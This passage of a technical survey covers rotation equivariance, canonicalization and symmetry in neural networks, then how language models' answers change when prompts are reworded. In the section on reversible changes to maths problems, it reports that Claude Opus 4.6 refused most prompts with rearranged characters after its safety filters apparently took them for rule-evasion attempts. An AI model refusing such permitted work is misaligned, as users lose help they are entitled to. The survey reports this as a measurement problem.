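Rotating a pixel image with interpolation can lose information and so cannot always be undone exactly. These rotations therefore do not form a group, and the proofs of exact invariance no longer apply. For example, a 45° rotation with the usual linear interpolation turns a single white pixel of brightness 1, next to the centre of a black picture, into three grey pixels with brightness 0.59, 0.21 and 0.21. Rotating back by 45° restores the original pixel to only 0.38 and spreads the rest of the light over its neighbours.

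Aliasing also affects the filters. A three-by-three filter has only eight pixels around its centre, 45° apart. A wave with seven cycles around the circle takes the same values at those eight angles as a wave with one cycle, so the network would use the wrong filter. Weiler and Cesa prevent this by leaving waves with many cycles out of the inner rings, but the result is still only approximately equivariant.

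*Rotation Equivariant Arbitrary-scale Image Super-Resolution* (2025) derives a bound on the rotation error of networks that enlarge pictures. The main factors in the bound are the pixel spacing and the number of orientations. A network built for quarter turns has exactly zero error under those turns. *A Geometric Approach to Steerable Convolutions* (2025) examines the part of the error that comes from sampling a limited number of directions. Doubling the number of samples halves the bound on this part with linear interpolation, but doesn't change it if each point takes the value of its nearest neighbour.

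Activation functions also contribute to the error. In *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) measured how quickly a network's output departs from perfect equivariance as a transformation begins. They applied this measure to hundreds of trained models and traced many violations to aliasing in activation functions and other common layers.

### How a stride can break exact symmetry

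Even for quarter turns, the symmetry is exact only if every layer treats the four sides of the image alike. For example, a max-pooling layer with two-by-two windows and a stride of two misses the last row and column of a five-by-five image. After a quarter turn, the layer misses a different part of the picture, so its output contains different numbers.

Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert (2023), in *Using and Abusing Equivariance*, prove that a layer avoids this only if

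(i − k) mod s = 0,

where i is the width of the input, k is the width of the filter or window, and s is the stride. In words, the last window has to end exactly at the edge. A filter three pixels wide with a stride of two passes this test on an image 33 pixels wide and fails on one 32 pixels wide. It also fails at 224 pixels, the usual size for ImageNet.

Edixhoven and colleagues showed that a network can exploit the gap. They trained a small network with group convolution and pooling over orientations to tell a picture from its own quarter-turned copy, which its design should make impossible. It succeeded perfectly on images 32 pixels wide and failed on images 33 pixels wide.

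Networks also learn to exploit the gap without being explicitly trained to. Edixhoven and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with group convolution to classify ImageNet photographs and compared its feature maps for rotated and unrotated images during training. In the last stage of the network, the difference fell at first, then rose higher than it had been before training. Orientation is a useful clue in ordinary photographs, but the difference also grew in a network trained on microscope images of tissue, which have no natural upright position. Edixhoven and colleagues could not explain this, but suggest that the network may have found an unknown bias in the data.

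They then trained networks with input sizes that pass or fail the test. The rotated scores are averages over the four quarter turns.

| Dataset and position | Ordinary CNN | Group convolution, fails the test | Group convolution, passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, upright | 93.2% | 94.8% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10, rotated | 52.7% | 79.2% | 93.4% |
| ImageNet, upright | 70.0% | 72.5% | 72.6% |
| ImageNet, rotated | 48.1% | 60.0% | 72.6% |
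| Tissue images, original | 85.4% | 87.5% | 87.4% |
| Tissue images, rotated | 82.4% | 86.7% | 87.4% |

Slightly changing the input size changed accuracy on rotated CIFAR-10 pictures by 14 percentage points. Testing only on upright pictures would hide this fault, and the network that has it would even score higher. Choosing the right input size adds almost no computation. Where that is not practical, *Group Equivariant Subsampling* (Xu, Kim and colleagues, 2021) offers subsampling layers that are exactly equivariant to both shifts and rotations, using an idea similar to adaptive polyphase sampling.

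### Why canonical forms jump

Canonicalization can turn a small change in the input into a large change in what the main network receives. For example, a rule might rotate two points in the plane about the origin until the first lies on the positive horizontal axis. If the first point is at (0.01, 0) and the second is at (0, 1), the rule leaves both in place. If the first point is instead at (−0.01, 0), the rule rotates both by half a turn, which sends the second to (0, −1). Moving the first point by 0.02 therefore moves the second point by 2 in the main network's input.

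A cleverer rule can't avoid such jumps, as a simpler case shows. Suppose adding a whole number to x makes no difference, so 0.3, 1.3 and 2.3 belong to the same orbit. The canonical form of x is then x plus some whole number. If the form never jumped, this whole number would stay the same as x moved from 0 to 1, and the form of 1 would be one more than the form of 0. But 0 and 1 are in the same orbit and must have the same form, so the form has to jump somewhere.

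Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, similarly prove that every canonical form for rotations of two or more points in the plane is discontinuous somewhere. No finite frame is guaranteed to keep a continuous network continuous under plane rotations either. For finite groups, they show that only averaging over the whole group guarantees continuity, at least when no transformation other than the identity leaves an input unchanged. Canonicalization and small frames save computation by skipping most of that average, but lose continuity as a result.

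The jump does harm only if the main network gives different answers for the two forms, which is likely for a network that needs canonicalization. An attacker can then target the canonicalizer, because a tiny change to the input may be enough to make it choose another orientation.

Weighting can remove the jump. In the example, one can align each point in turn, run the network on each result, and weight the outputs by how far the aligned point is from the origin. When the first point passes close to the origin, its alignment changes sharply, but the resulting output gets almost no weight. Dym and colleagues show that n rotations are enough for n points in the plane, so the network may need up to n passes instead of one. *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) instead uses the main network to help choose the form, and proves that this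 can preserve continuity. The reason is easiest to see when the output is the highest score over all orientations, because that score doesn't jump when a different orientation becomes the highest-scoring one.

### Adding rotation symmetry to large pretrained models

Mondal, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Equivariant Adaptation of Large Pretrained Models*, found that canonicalization can fail on a pretrained model because the canonicalizer may choose an orientation the model rarely saw in training, such as upside down. They therefore trained the canonicalizer to leave upright pictures as they are. Two of the models in the table classify CIFAR-10 pictures. The other two, Mask R-CNN and the Segment Anything Model (SAM), outline objects, and their scores are average precision instead of accuracy. The rotated scores are averaged over eight orientations for the classifiers and four for the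 others.

| Model | Upright, before | Rotated, before | Upright, after | Rotated, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 97.0 | 57.8 | 96.2 | 95.3 |
| Vision transformer | 98.1 | 63.6 | 96.1 | 95.1 |
| Mask R-CNN | 45.6 | 27.7 | 44.5 | 44.5 |
| SAM | 62.3 | 58.8 | 62.1 | 62.1 |

The pixel grid affects these results. With quarter turns, the upright and rotated scores agree almost exactly. With 45° steps, a gap of about one point remains, which Mondal and colleagues attribute to the distortions that rotation leaves in the picture. For SAM, the method increased the number of parameters by 0.3% and the running time by 7.3%.

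With a simpler canonicalizer, Mask R-CNN scored 35.8 on both upright and rotated pictures, but that was almost ten points below the original model's score on upright pictures.

Newer methods need no training. The method in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal, Feng and colleagues, 2025) generates several versions of a picture and keeps the one that looks most typical. It judges this with CLIP, which matches pictures to captions, and Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures. On plane rotations, it matched or beat Mondal and colleagues' trained canonicalizer. It also works for changes of lighting and viewpoint, but the invariance is only approximate for changes that cannot be undone.

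Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, compared about twenty ways of scoring candidate rotations. They tested a ResNet-50 on pictures of ImageNet objects turned at random and pasted onto new backgrounds. The network got 48.0% right on its own and 54.9% when its predictions were averaged over 16 rotations. When it was given a single chosen rotation instead, accuracy depended heavily on the score used to choose it. Choosing the rotation whose features were closest to those of stored training pictures gave 60.7%, while a score based on the classifier's own outputs gave only 48.3%.

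This method doesn't guarantee exact invariance, because several rotations may share the lowest score and the search may miss the best one. It also lowers accuracy on already upright pictures by turning some of them unnecessarily. Lindner and colleagues reduce this loss with a gate that leaves a picture alone unless its score is unusual. The gate restores most of the accuracy on untransformed inputs but loses some of the gain on transformed ones. It also weakens the invariance further, since two rotated copies with normal enough scores both pass through unchanged and may get different answers.

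In 2026, researchers also began to apply canonicalization to robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera pictures and written instructions into movements. *Eq.Bot* adds canonicalization around existing models without changing their design. *SAVLA* (2026) deals with a camera that views a table from an angle, so that turning the objects on the table also changes their shape and size in the picture. SAVLA estimates the turn and corrects the perspective, but its equivariance is only approximate because no correction can show the side of an object that the camera did not see.

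## Is it better to build a symmetry in or to learn it from data?

Group convolution and canonicalization take extra design work, and most large models use neither. Their developers rely on varied training data instead.

Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026), in *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*, set out the case for building the symmetry in. An ordinary network treats a molecule and its rotated copy as two unrelated lists of coordinates, so it has to learn the same chemistry again for many orientations. An equivariant network needs less data because it learns the chemistry once, and the symmetry holds exactly even for molecules unlike any in the training set.

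The case against building a symmetry in is that equivariant layers are complicated and often run slowly on standard hardware. The effort may be wasted if a flexible network can learn the symmetry from enough data. Supporters of this view often appeal to the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's argument that general methods with more computation tend to overtake methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) gives AlphaFold 3 as a prominent example. It predicts the structure of proteins, which have no preferred orientation, but its designers used an ordinary architecture with data augmentation.

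### How much symmetry ordinary networks learn

Early large-scale evidence for learning came from Gruver and colleagues, who measured how quickly equivariance breaks down as a transformation begins. Let gₜ be a transformation of size t, such as a shift by t pixels, and let g′ₜ be the matching change in the output. The Lie derivative is

d/dt [g′ₜ⁻¹ f(gₜx)] at t = 0.

For an equivariant network, the bracket always equals f(x), so the derivative is zero. For a classifier, whose output should stay the same, the derivative is the rate at which the output changes as the picture starts to move. Averaging the derivative's squared size over many pictures gives one number per network.

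Gruver and colleagues calculated this number for 410 image classifiers. CNNs and vision transformers of similar accuracy were about equally equivariant to shifts, even though convolution itself is equivariant to them. The more accurate networks were more equivariant whatever their design. Zhang's blur made a ResNet-50 more equivariant, but larger models, more data and better training methods generally had a greater effect. Some of those methods blend pairs of training pictures, which has no obvious connection with shifts.

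The models differ in many ways at once, so this is only a correlation. The measure also averages over very small movements, so a network can score well on it and still change its label for a minority of pictures after a one-pixel shift, as DINOv2 does.

Gruver and colleagues took a vision transformer that had learned to fill in missing parts of pictures and trained it further on rotated MNIST, where it misclassified 1.14% of the digits. Of two networks with rotation symmetry built in, Cohen and Welling's group-convolutional network misclassified 2.28% and Weiler and Cesa's steerable network 0.68%. These results show that learning can rival a built-in symmetry, but not that it can do so with equal data, because the transformer had already trained on other pictures.

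The learned symmetry was weaker away from the training data. Networks were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and even less so on medical images. CNNs and transformers had similar gaps, probably because both contain layers that cause aliasing.

### A controlled test on colliding objects

Brehmer and colleagues compared the two approaches on a task with an exact symmetry. A simulator drops three to ten rigid objects and lets them collide. The network receives the objects' surfaces at two moments, as meshes of triangles, and predicts the position of every triangle corner at the next moment. Rotating, moving or mirroring the whole scene, including the direction of gravity, changes the correct prediction in the same way.

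One network was a standard transformer. The other was the Geometric Algebra Transformer, which is equivariant to these transformations but otherwise has a similar structure. Brehmer and colleagues trained both in many sizes, with computing budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations and practically unlimited data. They fitted the test loss, here the mean squared error, with

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β,

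where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Choosing the best N and D for each computing budget C then gives

- standard transformer: L = 1.03/C^0.268
- equivariant transformer: L = 0.14/C^0.236

At every compute budget, the equivariant network's loss was about half the standard network's. Based on the fitted curve, the standard network would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its loss.

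The advantage may disappear with more compute. The standard network's exponent is slightly larger, so the two curves, if extrapolated, would meet at around 10²⁷ operations, far beyond the scale Brehmer and colleagues tested. But the uncertainty ranges of the exponents overlap, so the data are also consistent with a constant ratio.

They then fixed the budget at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the amount of distinct training data. With less data, the standard network fell further behind. Training it on randomly transformed copies closed this gap, but only if it went through the data thousands of times. When every example was new, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant network kept its lead because it used computation more efficiently.

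The practical advantage may be smaller than a factor of 13, because operation counts don't measure how fast the hardware performs the operations. The equivariant network used many small operations that left the processors idle at times. Two networks with the same operation count could differ in training time by up to a factor of ten.

### When the design changes the slope

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that building the symmetry in gives an advantage that grows with scale. A neural force field predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one. Rotating the atoms leaves the energy unchanged and rotates the forces.

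They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecular structures. In all four, atoms exchange information with their neighbours, but the networks represent geometry differently. The loss fell with computation C according to a power law, F/C^γ, with a different exponent γ for each kind of network. The last column converts the exponent into the reduction in loss from ten times as much computation.

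| Network | Geometric information | Exponent γ | Loss reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Relative positions, no symmetry | 0.142 | 28% |
| EGNN | Vectors | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | Finer angular patterns | 0.403 | 60% |

When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time instead of operations, the slopes also improved from unconstrained to more elaborate designs. This resolves the concern about slow hardware for this task.

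They conclude that developers should not leave a model to discover basic symmetries, especially at large scale. The table supports a narrower conclusion. The last three networks all build in rotation symmetry, but EGNN gains little over the unconstrained network, and most of the improvement comes from representing geometry in more detail. Allowing finer angular patterns also raised the exponent within eSEN, although every version was equivariant. Equivariance may make such detailed features practical, but it is evidently not enough to produce the steep slope.

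Teaching the symmetry to the unconstrained network did not raise its exponent above the value of about 0.14 that it had with fresh data. When the network made 100 passes through only 1% of the data, it overfitted unless it also trained on rotated copies, which restored that exponent. Adding a separate penalty for errors on five rotated copies of each example left the exponent unchanged and took six times as much computation per example.

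The two studies disagree on whether symmetry changes the exponent, and several differences could explain this. Brehmer and colleagues compared two transformers on simulated collisions. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh compared networks that pass messages between nearby atoms, after finding ordinary transformers unstable on their task. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a guide for particle physicists, adds that the ranking of two designs may depend on which resource is scarce, such as arithmetic, processor time, energy or data.

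### What this means for images and text

Both experiments are counterexamples to the general claim that scale makes built-in symmetry pointless, but they don't show how much an image model would gain from it. In physics, a rotated scene is exactly as valid as the original, and the network receives coordinates, which can be rotated without loss. Photographs usually have neither property, since most are upright and most rotations require interpolation. Among image models, built-in symmetry saved computation in *Quick ViTs* but greatly increased it in the alias-free CNN.

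For text, built-in and learned symmetry can be compared only where the symmetry is exact, as with the order of answer options. Rewordings do not form a group, so nobody can build an equivariant model for the comparison. Scale is another obstacle. The largest compute budget that Brehmer and colleagues tested was about a millionth of what the largest language models of 2024 used, and each of Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's networks had to fit in the memory of a single graphics processor.

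### What learning leaves undone

A learned symmetry depends on which transformations the training data cover. Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, tested this with small networks that predict how a scene will change. An ordinary network trained on a limited range of orientations had errors 13 to 17 times larger at the worst unseen orientation. An equivariant network had the same error at every orientation, as equivariance guarantees. Training the ordinary network on all rotations reduced the ratio to between 1.06 and 1.46.

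Equivariance makes a network's error the same in every orientation, but not necessarily small. In three dimensions, the equivariant network's squared error was still 43% of the error from predicting that nothing changes. On the orientations that both networks were trained on, the ordinary network, which was several times larger, was at least as accurate.

The missing symmetry can be one of notation rather than geometry. A robot's commands can state either the position a joint should reach or how far it should move. To move a joint from 30° to 50°, the command is 50 in the first notation and +20 in the second. If the current position is known, either command can be converted to the other. Karim and Chlon (2026), in *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written*, trained networks on the first notation to predict what a robot's camera would see four seconds later, then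 gave the networks the same commands in the second.

A prediction's score was the rank of the correct frame among 384 real camera frames, ordered by how well they matched the prediction. On a task with a two-armed robot, the average rank worsened from 6 to 62. Across three datasets, it became 2.6 to 13.4 times worse. When the network had to pick which of 32 commands would lead to a given goal, its success rate fell from 53% to 15%.

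The networks' failure on the second notation is unsurprising, because they had not been trained on it and received no label indicating which notation was in use. Increasing the training set from 150 to 1,200 examples greatly improved predictions in the familiar notation but barely changed those in the other.

Training on both notations recovered most of the lost performance. In the second notation, the average position improved to 6 and the success rate to 40%, although success in the first notation dropped from 53% to 44%. Predictions for the two notations still differed considerably on some inputs. Adding a penalty for disagreement, which is the idea behind consistency training, nearly removed these differences. On another dataset, of a robot pushing an object across a table, some predictions still pointed in opposite directions after training on both notations without the penalty.

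Covering every version is easy when there are only two, but Karim and Chlon also tried a task with far more. The network receives a list of numbers and predicts whether their median is above 0, their standard deviation above 0.8 and their range above 2. The order of the numbers doesn't affect the correct answer, but a list of 32 numbers has about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orderings. They compared an unconstrained network with one that ignores order by design. The last column shows how much the unconstrained network's predicted probability for one ordering typically differs from its average over orderings.

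| Numbers in list | Training examples | Accuracy, unconstrained | Accuracy, invariant | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,000 | 85.8% | 97.9% | 14 points |
| 8 | 100,000 | 96.8% | 99.5% | 2 points |
| 32 | 1,000 | 70.8% | 97.8% | 28 points |
| 32 | 100,000 | 81.0% | 99.3% | 15 points |

With 32 numbers, the invariant network did far better with 1,000 examples than the unconstrained one did with 100,000. So 100,000 examples can be far too few to learn a symmetry, even for a simple rule with no exceptions. The unconstrained network might still learn the symmetry with more examples, since the deviation was still shrinking as the data grew.

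### When a small model does better without the symmetry

More data cannot remove every symmetry failure. Chlon and Chlon (2026) prove in *Symmetry Breaking Is the Price of Finite Capacity* that a model with limited capacity can do better by breaking a symmetry of the task, even with unlimited symmetric data and perfect training.

Their simplest example is the cosine of the angle between two directions x and y in space, each given as a vector of length 1:

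x · y = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + x₃y₃.

The dot product of two three-dimensional vectors, x and y, does not change when both are rotated together. Computing it takes three products, each of which multiplies a number obtained from x by a number obtained from y. Suppose a model can compute only two. It can compute x₁y₁ + x₂y₂, which ignores the third axis. For two unit vectors along the first axis, this gives the correct answer, 1, but if both are rotated to point along the third axis, it gives 0, so the model is not invariant to rotation.

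An invariant model with two products does worse, because it can only give the same answer to every pair. For random directions, the three terms are uncorrelated and each has an average square of 1/9, so the best constant answer, 0, has a mean squared error of 1/3. The two-product model that isn't invariant misses only one term, so its error is 1/9. Ignoring a different axis would work equally well, and which axis the model ignores depends on training.

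Averaging the two-product model over all rotations gives ⅔ x · y. This average is invariant, but computing it takes three products again, which exceeds the budget.

In general, a symmetry sorts the directions a model can use into blocks that it mixes together. The three coordinates form one block under rotation. A symmetric model has to treat all directions in a block alike, so it must use the whole block or none of it. Suppose the model has a budget of k directions. Let Uₖ be the signal in the k strongest directions, and Iₖ the most signal that whole blocks can supply within the same budget. The price of symmetry is then

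(Uₖ − Iₖ) / (2σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the answers. The price is in units of log loss, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer.

The proof of the formula uses the fact that, with Gaussian noise, a model's log loss exceeds the minimum by the signal it misses, divided by 2σ². If the total signal is S, the best unrestricted model misses S − Uₖ and the best symmetric one misses S − Iₖ, so the symmetric model misses Uₖ − Iₖ more.

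Chlon and Chlon illustrate this with a budget of six. The strongest block has one direction with a signal of 1, the next has three with 0.64 each, and the third has five with 0.36 each. An unrestricted model uses the first two blocks and two directions of the third, for a total of 1 + 1.92 + 0.72 = 3.64. A symmetric model cannot use part of the third block, so its best total is 2.92, with two units of its budget unused. The penalty for symmetry is 0.72/(2σ²). With a budget of four or nine, whole blocks would fit exactly and there would be no penalty.

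### The same limit in attention heads

An attention head, one of the parallel attention units in a transformer layer, compares tokens this way. It matches a query with a key by adding up k products, where k is the size of the head. The comparison is limited to k products, however elaborate the computation before it.

Chlon and Chlon tested the theorem on small networks that compare directions in space. The target was a rotation-invariant similarity with blocks of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 directions. Adding whole blocks in order of strength exactly fills budgets of 1, 4, 9 and 16, and the researchers recorded this prediction before training. When the heads learned the similarity scores directly, the heads of these sizes were almost perfectly invariant. Rotating both directions changed their scores by a mean square of at most 0.007, compared with 0.20 to 0.87 at the other sizes tested.

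The theorem holds only approximately for real attention, which applies a softmax to the scores. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the softmax output, so a head doesn't need the block of one direction, and the predicted sizes become 3, 8 and 15. In tests of sizes 6 to 10, with attention spread almost evenly over 64 keys, only the head of size 8 was invariant, as predicted.

When attention concentrated on fewer keys, the head of size 8 also broke the symmetry, and it fitted the target better than any symmetric head built from whole blocks. Heads that broke the symmetry fitted better than these symmetric heads at 16 of the 20 sizes tested. At size 10, the trained head broke the symmetry but fitted worse than the best symmetric one, so the failure came from training missing a better solution, not from limited capacity.

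These experiments used artificial data, small networks and three training runs per setting. In large models, the limit probably matters little for comparing directions in three-dimensional space, since a head of size 64 has room for the first eight blocks. But the blocks grow quickly with dimension. In 16 dimensions, the first four have sizes 1, 16, 135 and 800, so a symmetric head of size 64 could use the cosine but nothing finer. Earlier layers of a deep network may also overcome the limit. Supplying invariant quantities, such as distances and angles, avoids the problem.

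### When the data only seem symmetric

A built-in symmetry can also discard useful information. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, distinguish a symmetric task from symmetric data. A coffee mug is still a mug when rotated, but most photographs show mugs upright. A classifier can use such regularities, for example to tell a handwritten 6 from a 9.

Lawrence and colleagues test whether a dataset is asymmetric by randomly transforming each example in half of it, then training a classifier to tell the two halves apart. If all orientations are equally common, the classifier can do no better than 50%. For random quarter turns of handwritten digits, it came close to the highest possible score, which is 87.5% because a quarter of the turns leave the digit unchanged. The classifier scored over 90% on ModelNet40, a collection of 3D models of everyday objects,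 and 98% on QM9, a collection of small molecules. Molecules have no natural orientation, but the software that generated the QM9 structures apparently aligned them.

Training with random rotations or using an equivariant network lowered accuracy on one dataset and improved it on another. On ModelNet40, an ordinary network trained without rotations classified 78% of the objects in the original test set correctly. With random rotations in training it scored 62%, and an equivariant network scored 60%. On QM7b, another strongly aligned collection of molecules, rotations in training nearly halved the error in predicting a molecule's dipole moment, a vector that describes how its charge is distributed. An equivariant network reduced the error further.

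One reason is that orientation helps to identify the objects in ModelNet40. A network could classify them correctly from orientation alone 12.5% of the time, compared with 8.9% after random rotation, but orientation gave almost no information about the molecular properties tested. The parts of a molecule also occur in more varied orientations than the whole. The test for asymmetry scored only 66% on small neighbourhoods of atoms in QM9, so a network that recognises these parts in any orientation may benefit even when whole molecules are aligned.

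Lawrence and colleagues also prove, for a simple linear model, that augmentation can hurt even when the correct answer is exactly invariant. This can happen when the model has more parameters than examples and a feature that depends on orientation is strongly correlated with an invariant one. The orientation-dependent feature then provides a second measurement of the same signal, and augmentation makes that measurement useless. With enough examples and no regularization, augmentation always helps in this model.

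The same problem can arise in text. One dataset for language models describes crystals as lists of atoms. The order of the atoms has no physical meaning, but shuffling them during training made a model worse at generating new crystals. Lawrence and colleagues found that a small language model could tell shuffled lists from the originals 95% of the time, so the original order followed a convention that the larger model may have been using.

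Which network is better also depends on where people will use it. The ModelNet40 network that scored 78% on upright objects fell to 17% on randomly rotated ones, while the network trained on rotations stayed at 62%.

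## How much do language models change their answers when a request is reworded, and why?

Researchers can't list every way to reword a request, so they write or generate a few and check whether the answer changes. Elazar and colleagues (2021) did this with ParaRel, a collection of fill-in-the-blank sentences that state the same fact in different words. The language models of the time often filled the blanks differently when the wording changed. In FormatSpread, Sclar and colleagues (2024) changed only the formatting, and a model's accuracy on some tasks varied by up to 76 percentage points, according to *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

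Multiple-choice prompts often begin with a few solved examples. Su and colleagues changed only the single character that separates these examples, trying 30 different symbols. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in many academic subjects, the gap between the best and worst separators was 18 to 29 points for three small open models and 46 points for GPT-4o. On a test of common sense, the gap was larger for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model (40 points) than for the 8-billion-parameter version (29 points).

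A gap of this kind depends heavily on the single worst case. GPT-4o scored 33% with a question mark as the separator but averaged 69% over all 30 symbols, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. Without the question mark, the standard deviation would be about 6 points.

### Reversible changes to maths problems

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, avoid the problem of altered meaning by using 13 changes that a short program can undo exactly. They applied them to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and in almost every case told the model how to reverse the change. There are four kinds:

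- Substitutions insert "not not" before adjectives and numbers, replace words with their opposites, or wrap words in meaningless symbols. A key explains the last two.
- Reversals put the sentences, the words, or the letters of each word in the opposite order.
- Interleavings mix two problems line by line, word by word or character by character, and ask for the solution to one of them.
- Grids arrange the characters in a pattern, such as down one column and up the next.

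Average accuracy fell by about 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and up to 54% for models with public weights. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52%, but mainly because it refused most prompts with rearranged characters. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged these prompts as attempts to get around its rules. The refusals are a practical problem, but they don't show how well Claude would have done if it had answered.

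Most of these changes encode the text rather than paraphrase it, and decoding seems to cause much of the difficulty. All the models did fairly well on the substitutions, the closest of the four kinds to ordinary rewording. Gemini solved 99% of the 2024 problems when every second line ran backwards, but only 65% when the same text ran down and up the columns. Golikov and colleagues also counted an answer as wrong if it reached a limit of about 32,000 tokens, so a model could fail by using too many tokens on decoding. The 54% is therefore a poor guide to how often these models would change their answers after an ordinary paraphrase.

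### Reworded tasks for agents

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested ordinary rewording on agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. They compared 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task. Their example of a rewording is "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan". They define

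prompt robustness = min(A₁/A₀, 1),

where A₀ is the agent's accuracy with the original wording and A₁ its accuracy with the paraphrases.

Prompt robustness varied substantially between models. The newest generally did slightly better than their predecessors, but many remained sensitive to wording. Rabanser and colleagues found this surprising because most of the models kept nearly all their accuracy when a tool failed or data arrived in a different format.

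They also ran every task five times with the same wording and calculated

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of the five runs that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. A task with four successes scores 0.36, and one with three scores 0.04. Consistency was low for all the models, including the newest, and smaller models often did as well as larger ones or better.

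The two scores can't be used to judge whether rewording changes an agent's results more than chance does, because they measure change differently. Prompt robustness compares average accuracies, so it misses changes that cancel out, as most did for shifted pictures. If rewording makes an agent fail 15 tasks it had solved and solve 15 it had failed, it still scores a perfect 1. Outcome consistency is calculated task by task, so it counts every such change. A fair comparison would apply the same task-by-task measure to runs with the same wording and runs with different wordings.

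### Separating wording from chance

Language models usually choose each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always takes the most likely token. Even then, results can vary between runs because rounding errors depend on how busy the server is.

This matters because a test that runs each wording once will count random variation as sensitivity to wording. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability a under one wording and b under another. Two runs with different wordings disagree about correctness with probability

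a(1 − b) + b(1 − a).

Two runs with the same wording disagree with probability 2a(1 − a) or 2b(1 − b), which averages to a(1 − a) + b(1 − b). Subtracting this from the first expression leaves

(a − b)².

This is the extra disagreement that the change of wording causes. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.7, runs with different wordings disagree 34% of the time and runs with the same wording disagree 30% of the time, so the change of wording adds only 4 percentage points. If the first wording always succeeds and the second always fails, the change of wording causes all the disagreement.

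### When the model is the judge

In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) measured disagreement with and without rewording in language models that grade other models' outputs, now a standard way to evaluate AI systems. They had Claude 3 Opus write four paraphrases of the instructions for each of several grading tasks. Five models then graded the same outputs under the original instructions and all four paraphrases, at a temperature close to zero.

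They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ),

where P is the observed rate of agreement and Pₑ the rate that chance alone would produce. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. When the models ran five times with identical instructions, kappa was 0.89. Subasic and colleagues report that it fell to 0.24 with reworded instructions, although their breakdown by task averages 0.40. Either figure is a large drop.

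| What the model judges | Kappa across wordings, average of five models |
|---|---|
| Whether an answer follows from the evidence | 0.69 |
| Whether an answer is correct | 0.47 |
| Whether a reply is specific | 0.39 |
| Whether a reply is understandable | 0.31 |
| How good an open-ended answer is, from 1 to 10 | 0.28 |
| Whether a reply is good overall | 0.26 |

Some of the rewordings may have changed the task. For example, the criterion is "understandable" in one version and "clear and easy to comprehend" in another, and a clumsy reply could meet only the first. But ten people who graded outputs under the same reworded instructions reached a kappa of 0.80, so differences in meaning are unlikely to account for most of the drop.

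Fleiss' kappa also treats a change from 7 to 8 on a ten-point scale as complete disagreement. This may help explain why the open-ended grades look so unstable, but it can't explain the low agreement on yes-or-no questions.

Randomness in sampling can cause about as much disagreement as rewording. When Subasic and colleagues raised a judge's temperature to 0.7, five runs with identical instructions had a kappa of only 0.39, similar to the task-by-task averages for reworded instructions.

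The practical effect depends on how people use the grades. On three datasets with human grades, the best wording's correlation with those grades was at most 0.02 higher than the original's. But in the judge's ranking of four models by their answers to reading-comprehension questions, 43% of the models' positions changed between wordings, while none changed on one of the dialogue tasks. If two models are almost equally good, a few different verdicts are enough to reverse their order.

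Subasic and colleagues argue that newer models have the same weakness, but they offer little evidence for it. They found that GPT-4o's and GPT-5.1's grades agreed closely on factual answers but little on summaries. That comparison doesn't measure how much either model changes its grades when the instructions change.

### Two studies that found little effect

In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested three prompts on eight models that reason at length before answering. The 1,037 questions came from the entrance exam for American law schools. One prompt simply asked for the answer, another told the model to act as an expert and follow a set method, and the third demanded only a letter. None of the eight models' overall accuracy differed significantly between prompts. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, Ku could also show that any differences were smaller than two percentage points.

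These prompts are different styles of instruction, not paraphrases, and the question itself never changed. Even so, a strong model's low error rates tightly limit how many of its answers could have switched between right and wrong. If GPT-5 gets 1.2% of the questions wrong with one prompt and 1.4% with another, its answers can differ in correctness on at most 2.6% of the questions. The limit is much looser for a weak model. The last column gives this limit for the first two prompts.

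| Model | Plain question | Expert role and method | Letter only | Most that could have changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 4.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.3% | 93.2% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.9% | 56.6% | 85.4% |

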